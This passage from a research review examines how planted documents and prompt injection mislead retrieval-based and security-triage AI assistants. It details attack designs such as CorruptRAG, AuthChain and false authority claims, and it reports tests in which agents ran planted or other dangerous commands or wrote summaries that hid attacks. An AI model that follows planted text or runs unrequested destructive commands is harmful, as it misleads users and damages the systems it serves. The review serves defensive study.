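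Company databases may be harder to attack in other ways. The experimental search ranked texts only by vector similarity. It had no access permissions and, unlike Microsoft's ranking, didn't favour documents from close colleagues. An attacker who can write only in a distant part of the company might find it harder to fill Dana's retrieved set than the HotpotQA results suggest. *Confundo* (2026) argues that current attack methods fail to capture the true risk under realistic conditions, but doesn't assume that the risk is smaller.

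The attacker also knew each question in advance. The black-box attack still succeeded between 79 and 93 per cent of the time when GPT-4 rephrased the questions, but it didn't work on different questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 of these, the search returned a planted passage for three, and none of the answers changed.

An attacker can predict some questions quite well, such as what a supplier's account number is or how long the company keeps its records. She would have more trouble predicting a question asked only once about an event that has just happened.

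Finally, every target question had a short answer that a program could look for. The researchers tested one other task, in which the model had to decide whether the retrieved passages supported a claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough information. The black-box attack produced the wrong verdict 97 per cent of the time, again with five planted passages and five places for retrieved passages. The researchers didn't measure success on open-ended questions, such as Bob's about how fleece jackets were selling in Whoville, where an answer can be partly right and a false passage may change only its emphasis.

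## One planted text against correct ones: later experiments

In PoisonedRAG's tests, a single planted passage among four genuine ones succeeded about half the time, but the results didn't show how many of the four contained the correct answer. That number matters to an attacker who can plant only one text, such as an email. A single planted text can displace only the lowest-ranked passage, so it usually has to succeed even though the model also sees the competing document.

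In 2025, two groups of researchers published attacks designed to work with one planted text against correct ones, with success rates mostly between 75 and 98 per cent. In a benchmark published the same year, success rates were much lower when the database contained a larger number of correct texts on the same question.

### An attack that calls the correct answer outdated

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which appeared in April 2025, argues that outnumbering the correct texts is often unrealistic, because it takes more work and is easier to notice. To check how many correct texts an attacker would have to outnumber, the researchers took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o mini assess the five passages that the search returned for each one without an attack. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four.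 PoisonedRAG's five planted passages were therefore more than it needed, but a single planted passage in the same database would also have had few relevant passages to compete with.

The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. As in PoisonedRAG, the text repeats the question, but it then presents the correct answer as an outdated mistake and the attacker's answer as the current one. One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the filled-in template as ordinary prose. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which the researchers think is easy because he can ask the assistant first. An employee could do that, but an outsider who can only send an email could not.

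A CorruptRAG text contains no instructions to the model, so it counts as false content. Unlike Eve's first report in ConfusedPilot, however, it includes a reason to disregard the other document.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of PoisonedRAG's three question sets, with five retrieved passages and four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These are the ranges of success rates over the four models, with one planted text per question:

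| Question set | CorruptRAG, both versions | Embedded instruction | PoisonedRAG, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85–97% | 67–85% | 52–69% |
| HotpotQA | 84–98% | 78–95% | 60–83% |
| MS-MARCO | 85–96% | 64–87% | 55–69% |

In one example, GPT-4o mini answered that Brazil hosted and won the first football World Cup. Uruguay did both, and the model had very probably learned this in training.

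The embedded instruction worked better than PoisonedRAG's false content with every model on every question set. In PoisonedRAG's own tests, the false content worked better, but those tests used five planted passages, which left little genuine text for an instruction to suppress. A single planted passage shares the prompt with four genuine ones, so it probably works better if it tells the model to disregard them.

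GPT-4o mini also scored the replies, and on MS-MARCO the success rates it gave were within four percentage points of a manual count. However, it judged only whether a reply contained the attacker's answer, so a reply that also gave the correct answer could have counted as a success.

### Five correct texts added

Another test comes closest to showing whether one planted text can override correct ones. For each target question, the researchers added five texts that supported the correct answer and increased the number of retrieved passages from five to ten, which left room for the planted text and all five correct ones. The assistant used GPT-4o mini.

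| Question set | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

PoisonedRAG's plain false claim nearly stopped working, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on about three questions in four. The results don't show how many of the five correct texts the search returned for each question, but PoisonedRAG's near failure suggests that correct texts did reach the model. If so, the model followed the planted text over correct ones in most of CorruptRAG's successes.

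### A document that answers the whole question

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a single planted document to work on questions that take several steps, such as where the director of a particular film was born. They explain that a simple forgery often fails, using an example in which the attacker plants a document that says Nagorno-Karabakh. Several retrieved documents mention the correct answer, Kosovo, and the model already knows it.

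Their attack, AuthChain, uses language models to write a document that covers every element of the question and how they are connected, so the document can answer the question without help from any other. The document also claims the support of a suitable institution and includes a recent date. Chang and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's questions, five retrieved passages and six models: three from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. HijackRAG, which they included for comparison, relies on an embedded instruction. These are average success rates over the six models with one planted document:

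| Question set | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87.0% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 81.5% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 56.2% | 43.7% |

Here the embedded instruction did worse than PoisonedRAG, whereas in the CorruptRAG tests it did better. HijackRAG was especially weak against the larger Llama model, with a success rate of 18 to 22 per cent. Whether an instruction helps evidently depends on its wording and on the model.

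AuthChain did best on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions. It may have had the least competition there, because the correct answer often has to be put together from two articles, while a planted document can give the whole answer. *One Shot Dominance* also uses PoisonedRAG's scoring rule, which can inflate success rates when genuine passages are present.

The researchers also used the method in defence, rewriting 323 genuine documents that supported the correct answer so that each covered the whole question. When half the documents in the database were false, the rewriting raised the share of correct answers from 80 to 88 per cent, averaged over three OpenAI models. When three-quarters were false, it raised the share from about 73 to about 83 per cent. A company's records policy should therefore be harder to override if it states the retention period for call recordings in one complete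 sentence than if it spreads the rule over several sections.

Earlier conversation also reduced AuthChain's success. With GPT-3.5, three rounds of related discussion before the target question lowered its success rate from 90 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA, and from 74 per cent on both other datasets to 54 and 57 per cent. Chang and colleagues suspect that the discussion supplied evidence for the correct answer. If so, an employee is easier to mislead when they haven't already been discussing the subject with the assistant.

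Some assistants search images of document pages instead of extracted text. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2026), in *One Pic Is All It Takes*, attacked such assistants with a single altered image. When the attacker knew both the retriever and the answering model, the image ranked first in every run with an older retriever and in 40 to 80 per cent of runs with two newer ones. Images built against different models were never retrieved. By default, the assistant retrieved only one page, so a planted image that ranked first displaced every genuine page. When the assistant retrieved five pages, images designed for the default no longer produced the attacker's answer. Images designed for five pages worked fairly often with the older retriever but failed with the newer ones. The study is therefore better evidence that a planted image can displace genuine pages than that it can override them when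 they are retrieved together.

### When the database repeats the correct answer

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran 13 attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Five of the eight researchers had also worked on CorruptRAG, so they were testing their own attack along with other people's.

The researchers used the three familiar question sets and two others, SQuAD and BoolQ, and made two expanded versions of each database. GPT-4o mini wrote additional texts supporting the correct answer, five per target question for the medium version and 30 for the large one. Each text began with the question to help the search find it. With 100 target questions, this added only 500 or 3,000 texts to databases of millions.

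Success dropped sharply for all the attacks that had worked on the original databases. The table gives the results for four of them on Natural Questions, with the planted share of the retrieved set in brackets:

| Attack | Original database | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| Embedded instruction | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
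| CorruptRAG, template | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

The bracketed figures are the benchmark's F1 scores for retrieval. An F1 score combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted, P, with the share of planted passages that were retrieved, R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Some attacks reach an F1 score of 1.00 on other question sets. With five texts retrieved per question, this is possible only if five texts were planted for each. Precision and recall are then always equal, so F1 is the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

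The benchmark started with five planted texts that almost filled the retrieved set, and the added texts then pushed most of them out, so it didn't test one planted text against many correct ones. This displacement helped the defender. The template version of CorruptRAG fell from 89 to 14 per cent mainly because the search had stopped finding it.

When the search found the planted text, the attack still worked quite often. A planted share of 7 per cent means about 35 planted passages across the 100 retrieved sets, so at most about 35 questions had one. The attack succeeded on 14 questions, or at least two in five of those that had a planted passage. The same calculation gives minimums of about a quarter to two-fifths on the other four question sets.

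The table also shows how much the content of a planted text matters. After the researchers added five correct texts, PoisonedRAG's passages made up 48 per cent of the retrieved set and succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CorruptRAG's rewritten passages made up 40 per cent but succeeded 50 per cent of the time.

CorruptRAG's template version still succeeded 80 per cent of the time against five added texts in its own study, but only 14 per cent of the time in the benchmark. The most likely reason is that the study retrieved ten passages and the benchmark only five. Zhang and colleagues found that on the medium version of Natural Questions, both versions of CorruptRAG became more effective as the number of retrieved passages rose from five towards 30. Retrieving more passages let the planted texts back in, and they often still produced the attacker's answer even though more correct texts came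 in with them. Retrieving more passages can therefore make CorruptRAG more effective, although it helped against PoisonedRAG in the earlier tests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a database can passively make an assistant more robust. But their expanded databases are a favourable case, because a company rarely has 30 texts that each begin with an employee's exact question, although a page of frequently asked questions comes close. Repetition also means that whenever the retention period changes, somebody has to find and correct every copy, and any copy they miss will contradict the new policy.

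### What a model does when its sources disagree

The benchmark's prompt told the model to provide only the final answer, without explanations, so an assistant that noticed the conflict couldn't mention it without breaking its instructions. CorruptRAG's prompt also asked for short answers. These success rates measure which answer a model picks when it has to pick one, not how often an assistant that is free to explain itself would give both, as Copilot did in ConfusedPilot's failed attack.

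*Hidden Commitment* (2026) separates three things that a success rate combines: whether the model notices that two documents disagree, which one it uses for its answer, and whether it tells the user about the disagreement. The test gives a model a question and two long documents with incompatible answers. A model might notice the conflict but answer from one document without mentioning it, and the user couldn't tell this from a model that hadn't noticed. For Dana, whether the model reports the disagreement matters most, because an assistant that reports both "90 days" and "one year" prompts her to check.

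DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the ten in the benchmark, did little better against these two attacks than DeepSeek-V3, although it works through a problem in text before answering and DeepSeek-V3 answers directly. On the original Natural Questions database, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded 91 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and 93 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, and the embedded instruction succeeded 94 per cent of the time with both. The attacks succeeded less often with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 79 per cent for CorruptRAG and 65 per cent for the instruction.

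This is weak evidence against reasoning as a defence, because planted passages made up over 90 per cent of what the models received, so DeepSeek-R1 seldom had a contradiction to reason about. All ten models also predate mid-2025. Newer reasoning models may do better with mixed evidence, but researchers have begun to design single-document attacks that specifically target reasoning, such as *AdversarialCoT* (2026).

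Research on honest mistakes, much of it about conflicts between a retrieved passage and what the model learned in training, offers some guidance on how models choose. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the results depend on how researchers write the conflict. Some replace one name in a genuine passage, while others write a coherent alternative account, which models are highly receptive to when it is the only outside source. This difference may help explain why AuthChain and CorruptRAG do better than a simple forgery.

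Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for settling conflicts between retrieved text and the model's memory can be right everywhere. Under any fixed rule, such as always following the retrieved text or always trusting memory, an assistant's score changes in a straight line with the share of retrieved texts that are reliable. The best attainable score follows a curve that bends upwards, so a fixed rule can match it in some conditions but falls below it in others. They also show that a symmetric measure of how far the two sources disagree carries no information about which one is right. An assistant needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often retrieved text is correct.

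A planted document makes such an estimate misleading. Nearly all of a company's files may be accurate, giving the assistant good reason to trust them in general, but the one file about a supplier's bank details may be false because an attacker targeted that subject.

### Number, recency and authority

Chang and colleagues also tested directly how much correct documents help, and how far a claim of authority can offset them. They used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. For each, they took a genuine document and replaced the correct answer with a false one. They then made a second version of the forgery with an institution's endorsement and a recent date, and mixed each version with correct documents in different proportions. These are average success rates for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o:

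| Correct share of the documents | Plain forgery | Forgery with endorsement and date |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 32% | 61% |
| Two-thirds | 13% | 45% |
| Three-quarters | 9% | 45% |

Correct documents were very effective against the plain forgery. They helped less against the endorsed one, and raising their share from two-thirds to three-quarters made no difference on average. GPT-4o resisted the plain forgery best, with the attack's success rate falling from 18 to 3 per cent as the share of correct documents rose. Against the forgery with an endorsement and date, the rates were 56 and 46 per cent, about the same as for GPT-4.

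The number of agreeing passages is also an unreliable guide to the truth. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* warns that several retrieved copies may derive from a single article. *ConflictRAG* (2026), a method for resolving conflicts between documents, gives credit for agreement but acknowledges that this may favour an incorrect majority. An attacker can create such a majority with one long file that splits into several matching passages.

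The evidence on recency is less clear, because both attacks combine it with other cues. The CorruptRAG paper tested the effect of deleting words that marked the correct answer as old or the false one as new. Success fell by at most six percentage points. But each test deleted only one word, so the rest of the text still implied that the correct answer had been superseded. The experiment doesn't show how well CorruptRAG would work without any appearance of recency.

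Preferring newer documents is sensible because companies replace their policies. ConflictRAG, for instance, favours the latest source when documents describe different periods, and takes the dates from file records or from the text itself. An attacker can write any date in the text. File records are harder to fake, but he may not need to, because a planted file often really is the newest on its subject.

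Claims of authority have a similar weakness, because a model that reads only the text can't tell whether the institution really endorsed the claim. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines how the stated authority of a claim affects whether a model follows it or its own memory. In one illustration, the text gives the answer as purple where the model remembers green, and the response varies with how authoritative the framing is. *One Shot Dominance* can't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the date, because it added both together. A later attack, *ToxicRAG* (2026), also combines such cues in its planted text, which claims that circumstances have changed and that several authorities now agree on the new answer.

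In Dana's company, several correct documents would probably outweigh a planted file that only gave the retention period as one year. They would be less reliable against a file claiming that the legal department had extended the period last month. A real extension could look the same to the model, because it could also appear as one new file that contradicts several older ones and names the department that approved the change.

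## Tests on assistants that read logs, tickets and malware

Suppose somebody uses an administration tool on a payroll server at Dana's company at two in the morning and sets off an alert. An analyst asks an assistant whether to dismiss it. The assistant reads the log entries behind the alert, which include the command the person typed and the reason they gave for needing the tool. It may also look up the company's runbook (staff instructions) for that server and find a note that a contractor does maintenance there at night.

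The assistant uses the runbook as background knowledge when it judges the log entries, which are the evidence. An attacker can write log entries simply by attacking, since logs record what he types or sends, but he needs access to the company's files to change the runbook. A planted runbook resembles the planted files in Copilot because the assistant finds it by searching and treats it as the company's own information. Most published tests on security assistants put the attacker's text in the evidence instead.

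### Two products and one piece of malware

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers run their systems on Google Cloud, can explain log entries. The security company Tenable found that an attacker could plant instructions for it in those entries. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker sends the target organisation a specially crafted request, which is recorded in a log file, and Cloud Assist processes the text when a user asks about the log. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the flaw as medium severity and warns that the attacker could misuse Gemini's connections to other services or lead the user to a phishing link. Google had fixed the flaw by the time Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) appeared on 30 September.

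Cloud Assist read the planted text directly as evidence. The harms Tenable warns of resemble those in the Slack attack, where the attacker wanted to obtain a secret and get a user to click a link. Getting an intrusion dismissed as harmless is a different goal, and Tenable's finding doesn't show how often an attacker would achieve it.

ServiceNow's software, which many companies use for help-desk tickets, includes AI agents called Now Assist that can discover one another and pass on work. The security company AppOmni found that attackers could use prompt injection to exploit this and carry out unauthorized actions, even with protection features switched on. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that an agent with few permissions can recruit one with more. The Hacker News (2025) lists copying company data, changing records and gaining higher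 privileges among the possible effects. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told the site that this was "expected behavior" under certain default settings rather than a bug.

The danger in Now Assist comes from what the agents can do once one of them follows a planted instruction. The danger would be much the same whether that agent was processing the text as part of its task or had found it in a search. The case still bears indirectly on triage, because an agent that can change records could also change those that analysts consult later.

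Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a piece of malware containing a message that told any AI model analysing the file to disregard its previous instructions. Check Point showed that the message failed against some language models. Its own AI analysis system classified the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted manipulation, according to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*.

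Here too the model read the text directly as evidence. This is the only case in the section where someone other than the researchers planted the text, but it's a single file, and Check Point thinks it looks like an isolated component or a prototype. The file's author also used a crude kind of instruction, which later experiments found to be about the least effective.

### Labels, summaries and advice

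Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic security logs and gave the logs directly to GPT-4o mini as evidence. The model had to label each log, summarize it or recommend a response. Each test used 200 logs, and only the 120 that recorded an attack contained planted text.

In this table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate without a defence. The second is the rate when the researchers marked the log fields as untrusted data and restricted the model to a few fixed replies.

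| Planted text | Attack labelled harmless | Misleading summary | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim to speak for the security team | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of trusted output | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The results tables give no error rate for logs without planted text, but the first column contains a rough substitute. With two of the four kinds of planted text, the model didn't label a single malicious log as harmless. It could evidently recognize these attacks, so the 68 per cent is very probably the work of the false claim of authority. (A clumsy order might also have made the model more suspicious than it would have been otherwise.)

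Summaries were much easier to manipulate than labels. Imitating trusted output rarely made the model label an attack harmless, but in 96 per cent of cases the model wrote a summary that left the attack out, played it down or described it as needing no action. An analyst who reads only the summary may never open the log. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a monitoring system that looks for wrong labels would also miss these cases.

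Marking the fields as untrusted data cut the success rate of false claims of authority on labels from 68 to 15 per cent. Also restricting the model to fixed replies unexpectedly raised the rate to 33 per cent. The researchers suspect that with so few replies available, the model's deference to the supposed colleague leads to more wrong decisions. The average success rate across all tasks and kinds of planted text fell from 26.6 per cent without a defence to 11.8 per cent with the strictest one. Both averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, so they understate the risk from an attacker who picks an effective one.

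The researchers also wrote a simple program to simulate the model, with its behaviour set to match earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would make the model mislabel 92 per cent of attacks, but the real model mislabelled none. Old success rates can therefore be far too high or too low for a newer model.

Two other experiments on logs report very different attack success rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted instructions. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average and 88.2 per cent at most. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together removed 90.4 per cent of the successes, leaving a rate of 8.4 per cent. The attacks had four aims: hiding an intrusion,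 raising false alarms, extracting data and taking over the model's output. Only the first two would change a triage decision, so the average doesn't measure the share of real alerts that a model would dismiss.

*The blind sentinel*, a self-published study by the Emerging Evaluations Project, attacked a summarizer for security logs and succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1 per cent). The runs covered five open models and nine test conditions, so the overall rate depends on the mix of models and conditions. The planted text was in a log, which the summarizer, a retrieval assistant, retrieved as evidence to summarize. The study therefore did not test planted background knowledge.

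### Cover stories in simulated alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes the experiment closest to triage as analysts practise it. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems, with 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. Software combined suspicious signals into alerts, and a language model selected which ones an analyst should see. For each alert, the model received the alert itself, up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the people and machines involved. The system closed any alert that the model classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data.

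Even without planted text, the models made serious mistakes. They removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but of 39 attacks that the software had detected, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 17 without an alert and the stronger Gemini 4 left 12. The effect of planted text has to be measured against this baseline, because a model that would have closed an alert anyway hasn't been fooled by the attacker.

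Fixed instructions in the fields an attacker can write had almost no effect. They caused flash-lite to close one additional case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model write the planted text, see the verdict and try again:

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a field the attacker could write in | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
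| Share of the others closed after further attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |
| The same, with a stricter rule for closing alerts | 30% | 8% |

Flash-lite closed about 34 of its 46 attacks and Gemini 4 closed about 8 of its 28, including the cases they would have closed anyway. The stricter rule let a model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the software's risk score was below 0.9.

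The planted texts that worked gave false justifications rather than instructions. One presented the attacker's tool as part of an authorized emergency repair, and another cited a ticket number as the reason for an action. Telling the model to treat every field as data can't help much here, because the false claim is part of the data. An analyst could look up the ticket, but the model in these tests had only the events and the identity details.

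The tests with repeated attempts favor the attacker, who saw each verdict. A real intruder seldom learns whether the company dismissed an alert about him, though he may guess that it did if nobody locks him out. The single-attempt figures are therefore more realistic, and they are fairly low. The simulation also gives the defender unusually complete logs.

Canale then built a fuller system in which fixed rules sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts. Of the 127 attacks the system detected, only 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it lost none of them. An attacker who planted excuses aimed at seven of the 25 got none past the analysts. Gemini 4 closed two of the alerts he targeted, but each of those two attacks had set off another alert that he couldn't influence. In three new simulations without planted text, Gemini 4 lost four attacks, so its earlier perfect score was partly luck.

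### Agents that act on what they read

A false excuse in a log can mislead an assistant that only gives advice. Some agents can also run commands, and *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether text planted in cloud logs could make such agents run an attacker's commands. The agents investigated technical faults rather than security alerts, and they read the planted text directly as evidence. Shah's software intercepted their commands before any damage could be done.

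He gave each of eight models 32 planted texts, five times each, and ten harmless logs, also five times each. These are the results when the agents had permission to fix problems:

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command, planted text present | Ran any dangerous command, harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
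| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The last column affects how some of the others should be read. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, but more than half of those it ran on the planted logs were the attacker's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19 per cent of trials with planted text and in none without. It had flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of the trials, so recognizing an attack didn't always stop it from running dangerous commands.

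Planted texts that imitated company procedures were the hardest to resist. GPT-4o refused one openly labelled as a system override in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented operating procedure in all five. Devstral justified a planted command with the sentence "The resolution is documented in the logs." The agents could read logs and other cloud resources, but the tests gave them no collection of genuine procedures to compare with the false ones planted in the evidence.

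When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not fix anything, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. The eighth, Llama, ran it in 30 per cent. This is good evidence for limiting what an agent may do. It doesn't show that the agent's report can be trusted, because Shah counted commands and didn't measure whether the report recommended the attacker's fix. The commercial detectors he tested missed nearly all of the 32 planted texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught one and Google's Model Armor caught none.

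### False write-ups in a knowledge base

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) did plant background knowledge. Their agents tried to exploit security weaknesses in practice puzzles and real software, and could search 8,651 write-ups explaining how such weaknesses work. The researchers added a write-up containing a false technical claim, for example that some built-in protection makes an attack impossible, but no instruction to the model. They then judged whether the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the planted write-up, which by definition can't happen without planting.

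The researchers compared Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on puzzles where the models had a false write-up and no correct one. Claude adopted the false claim in all five of its puzzles in this comparison, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. In most of these tests, the researchers gave the planted write-up directly to the model. When the agent had to search for itself, the planted write-up often appeared at or near the top of the results.

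The tests on 11 real vulnerabilities used Claude Opus 4.6. The model rejected the false claim about all three well-known ones, including Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended, and it accepted the claim about seven of them. It rejected the claim about the eighth because it had learned enough about the software to identify the error. An earlier Claude model had accepted that claim.

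Park and colleagues explain the pattern by how an agent could check a claim:

- It can check some claims against the code or settings in front of it, and it rejects the false ones.
- It can check others only against what it learned in training, so the result depends on the model.
- It can't check the rest at all without running the software or inspecting the exact version, and it accepts them.

The explanation is plausible but partly circular. For the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned these levels knowing the results, so they were likely to put a claim that every model accepted in the third group. The contrast between old and new vulnerabilities doesn't have this problem. Also, in one puzzle the agent accepted the claim when given the write-up directly, but rejected it in the full test after finding code that contradicted it.

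Two defences helped. When the prompt told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't, adoption fell from 100 per cent to zero or almost zero in all five puzzles tested. Having the agent compare several sources also reduced adoption substantially where a correct write-up existed, though the researchers don't give a figure. Comparing sources did little when the false write-up was the only one on the subject.

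In several puzzles, the agent read a false account of why a real weakness couldn't be exploited and dismissed the weakness. The agent was hunting for weaknesses rather than doing triage, but an analyst's assistant could dismiss a real alert for the same reason. Security teams also keep collections of reports on attackers and their methods, known as threat intelligence. No known test plants a document in such a collection, and these public write-ups are the nearest substitute.

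### A planted runbook that nobody followed

There appears to be no published test that plants a false runbook, wiki page or closed ticket and then measures triage verdicts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) covers a model that wrongly dismisses real alerts, but the attacker tampered with the model's training rather than the documents it reads. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), treats tickets and runbooks as possible attack routes and calls for tests that include incorrect tickets and outdated runbooks.

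*TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) reports the closest published test, on an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of computers. The researchers caused four kinds of fault, such as a program running out of memory, and asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, what had gone wrong. The model received log lines and system records as evidence, and runbooks as background knowledge. The researchers had planted one runbook containing an instruction to recommend deleting the whole namespace, the section of the system that contained the affected programs.

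A filter that looks for embedded instructions rejected this runbook in all 80 analyses run with the filter on. With the filter off, the runbook reached the model in all 20 analyses, but the model never recommended the deletion. It named the right fault in 17 of those 20 analyses, compared with 18 of the equivalent 20 with the filter on. Patel and colleagues say that the filter prevented nothing in this setting.

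Zero successes in 20 runs is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the runs had been independent, a true success rate of nearly 14 per cent would produce no successes about one time in 20. The runs covered only four faults, each repeated five times with the model set to always give its most likely answer, so they provide less information than 20 different incidents would.

The planted runbook was also easy to reject because it called for a drastic action unrelated to the fault, while the evidence pointed clearly to another cause. A runbook that falsely described the alert as a known effect of nightly maintenance would require nothing unusual of the model, and the log entries might fit that explanation. Because the assistant loaded its runbooks from disk instead of searching for them, the test didn't show whether a planted runbook would have outranked the genuine ones.

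## Which defences stop planted instructions, and which stop planted falsehoods

The filter in Patel and colleagues' test rejected the planted runbook because it contained an order. A false note about nightly maintenance contains no order, so the filter would have had no reason to reject it. Most of what Microsoft has published about protecting Copilot also deals with keeping the model from following planted orders or limiting the damage if it does. A defence against false content needs information from outside the planted passage, such as what other passages state or who wrote them.

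### Microsoft's layers

In July 2025, Microsoft described its defences in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. One layer uses a technique called Spotlighting, which is meant to keep the model from mistaking retrieved text for instructions. Spotlighting alters the retrieved text and adds an instruction not to obey anything in the altered part. The simplest version puts a random marker before and after the text. Another puts a special character between all the words, and a third encodes the text in a form that the model can decode but that looks nothing like the user's request.

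Prompt Shields is a separate layer, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages to recognize text meant to direct a model. When it flags text, the application has to block that text or respond in some other way.

Microsoft expects some planted instructions to get past both, so it also limits what those instructions can do. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an image in an answer could carry data to an attacker's server, Microsoft blocked that route. It has also blocked certain untrusted links. Companies can keep labelled files away from Copilot, and a user has to approve an email that Copilot drafts before it is sent.

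Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic, and Microsoft says that detecting embedded instructions with certainty is still an open research problem. Blocking a leak route is deterministic. If an assistant never loads images from unknown servers, no planted instruction can make it leak data by loading one. But the guarantee covers only that route, and EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through a route that was still open.

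These guarantees do little to protect an employee from a false answer. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, and it describes two kinds of impact, stolen data and actions the user didn't intend. Neither happens when Copilot reports the wrong bank account. Asking for the user's consent wouldn't help either, because the employee intends to make the payment. Copilot therefore depends mainly on its probabilistic layers to stop a planted instruction that only changes the answer.

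The later changes to Copilot don't seem to alter this. The March 2026 fix dealt at least partly with links and display, and the email protection announced in July 2026 is presumably probabilistic as well.

There are few independent tests of these two layers, and their results are mixed. Prompt Shields missed nearly all of Shah's planted log texts. Marking untrusted text did much better in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, but they tested only one small model.

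### Orders and falsehoods against recent models

A model may also resist an order without help from any of these layers. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured this in August 2026 on PoisonedRAG's three question sets. They used only questions that the assistant answered correctly before the attack, planted one document for each, and gave the model five retrieved passages. These are attack success rates for four of their eight models, averaged over the question sets:

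| Model | Embedded instruction | False update (CorruptRAG, rewritten) | Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 79% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 37% | 52% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 did far worse than the much older GPT-4o, so newer models aren't always safer. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate of the embedded instruction fell by 39 percentage points, but that of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated, fell by only about six. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 to resist instructions in retrieved text, but the improvement hardly extended to false claims that a fact had changed.

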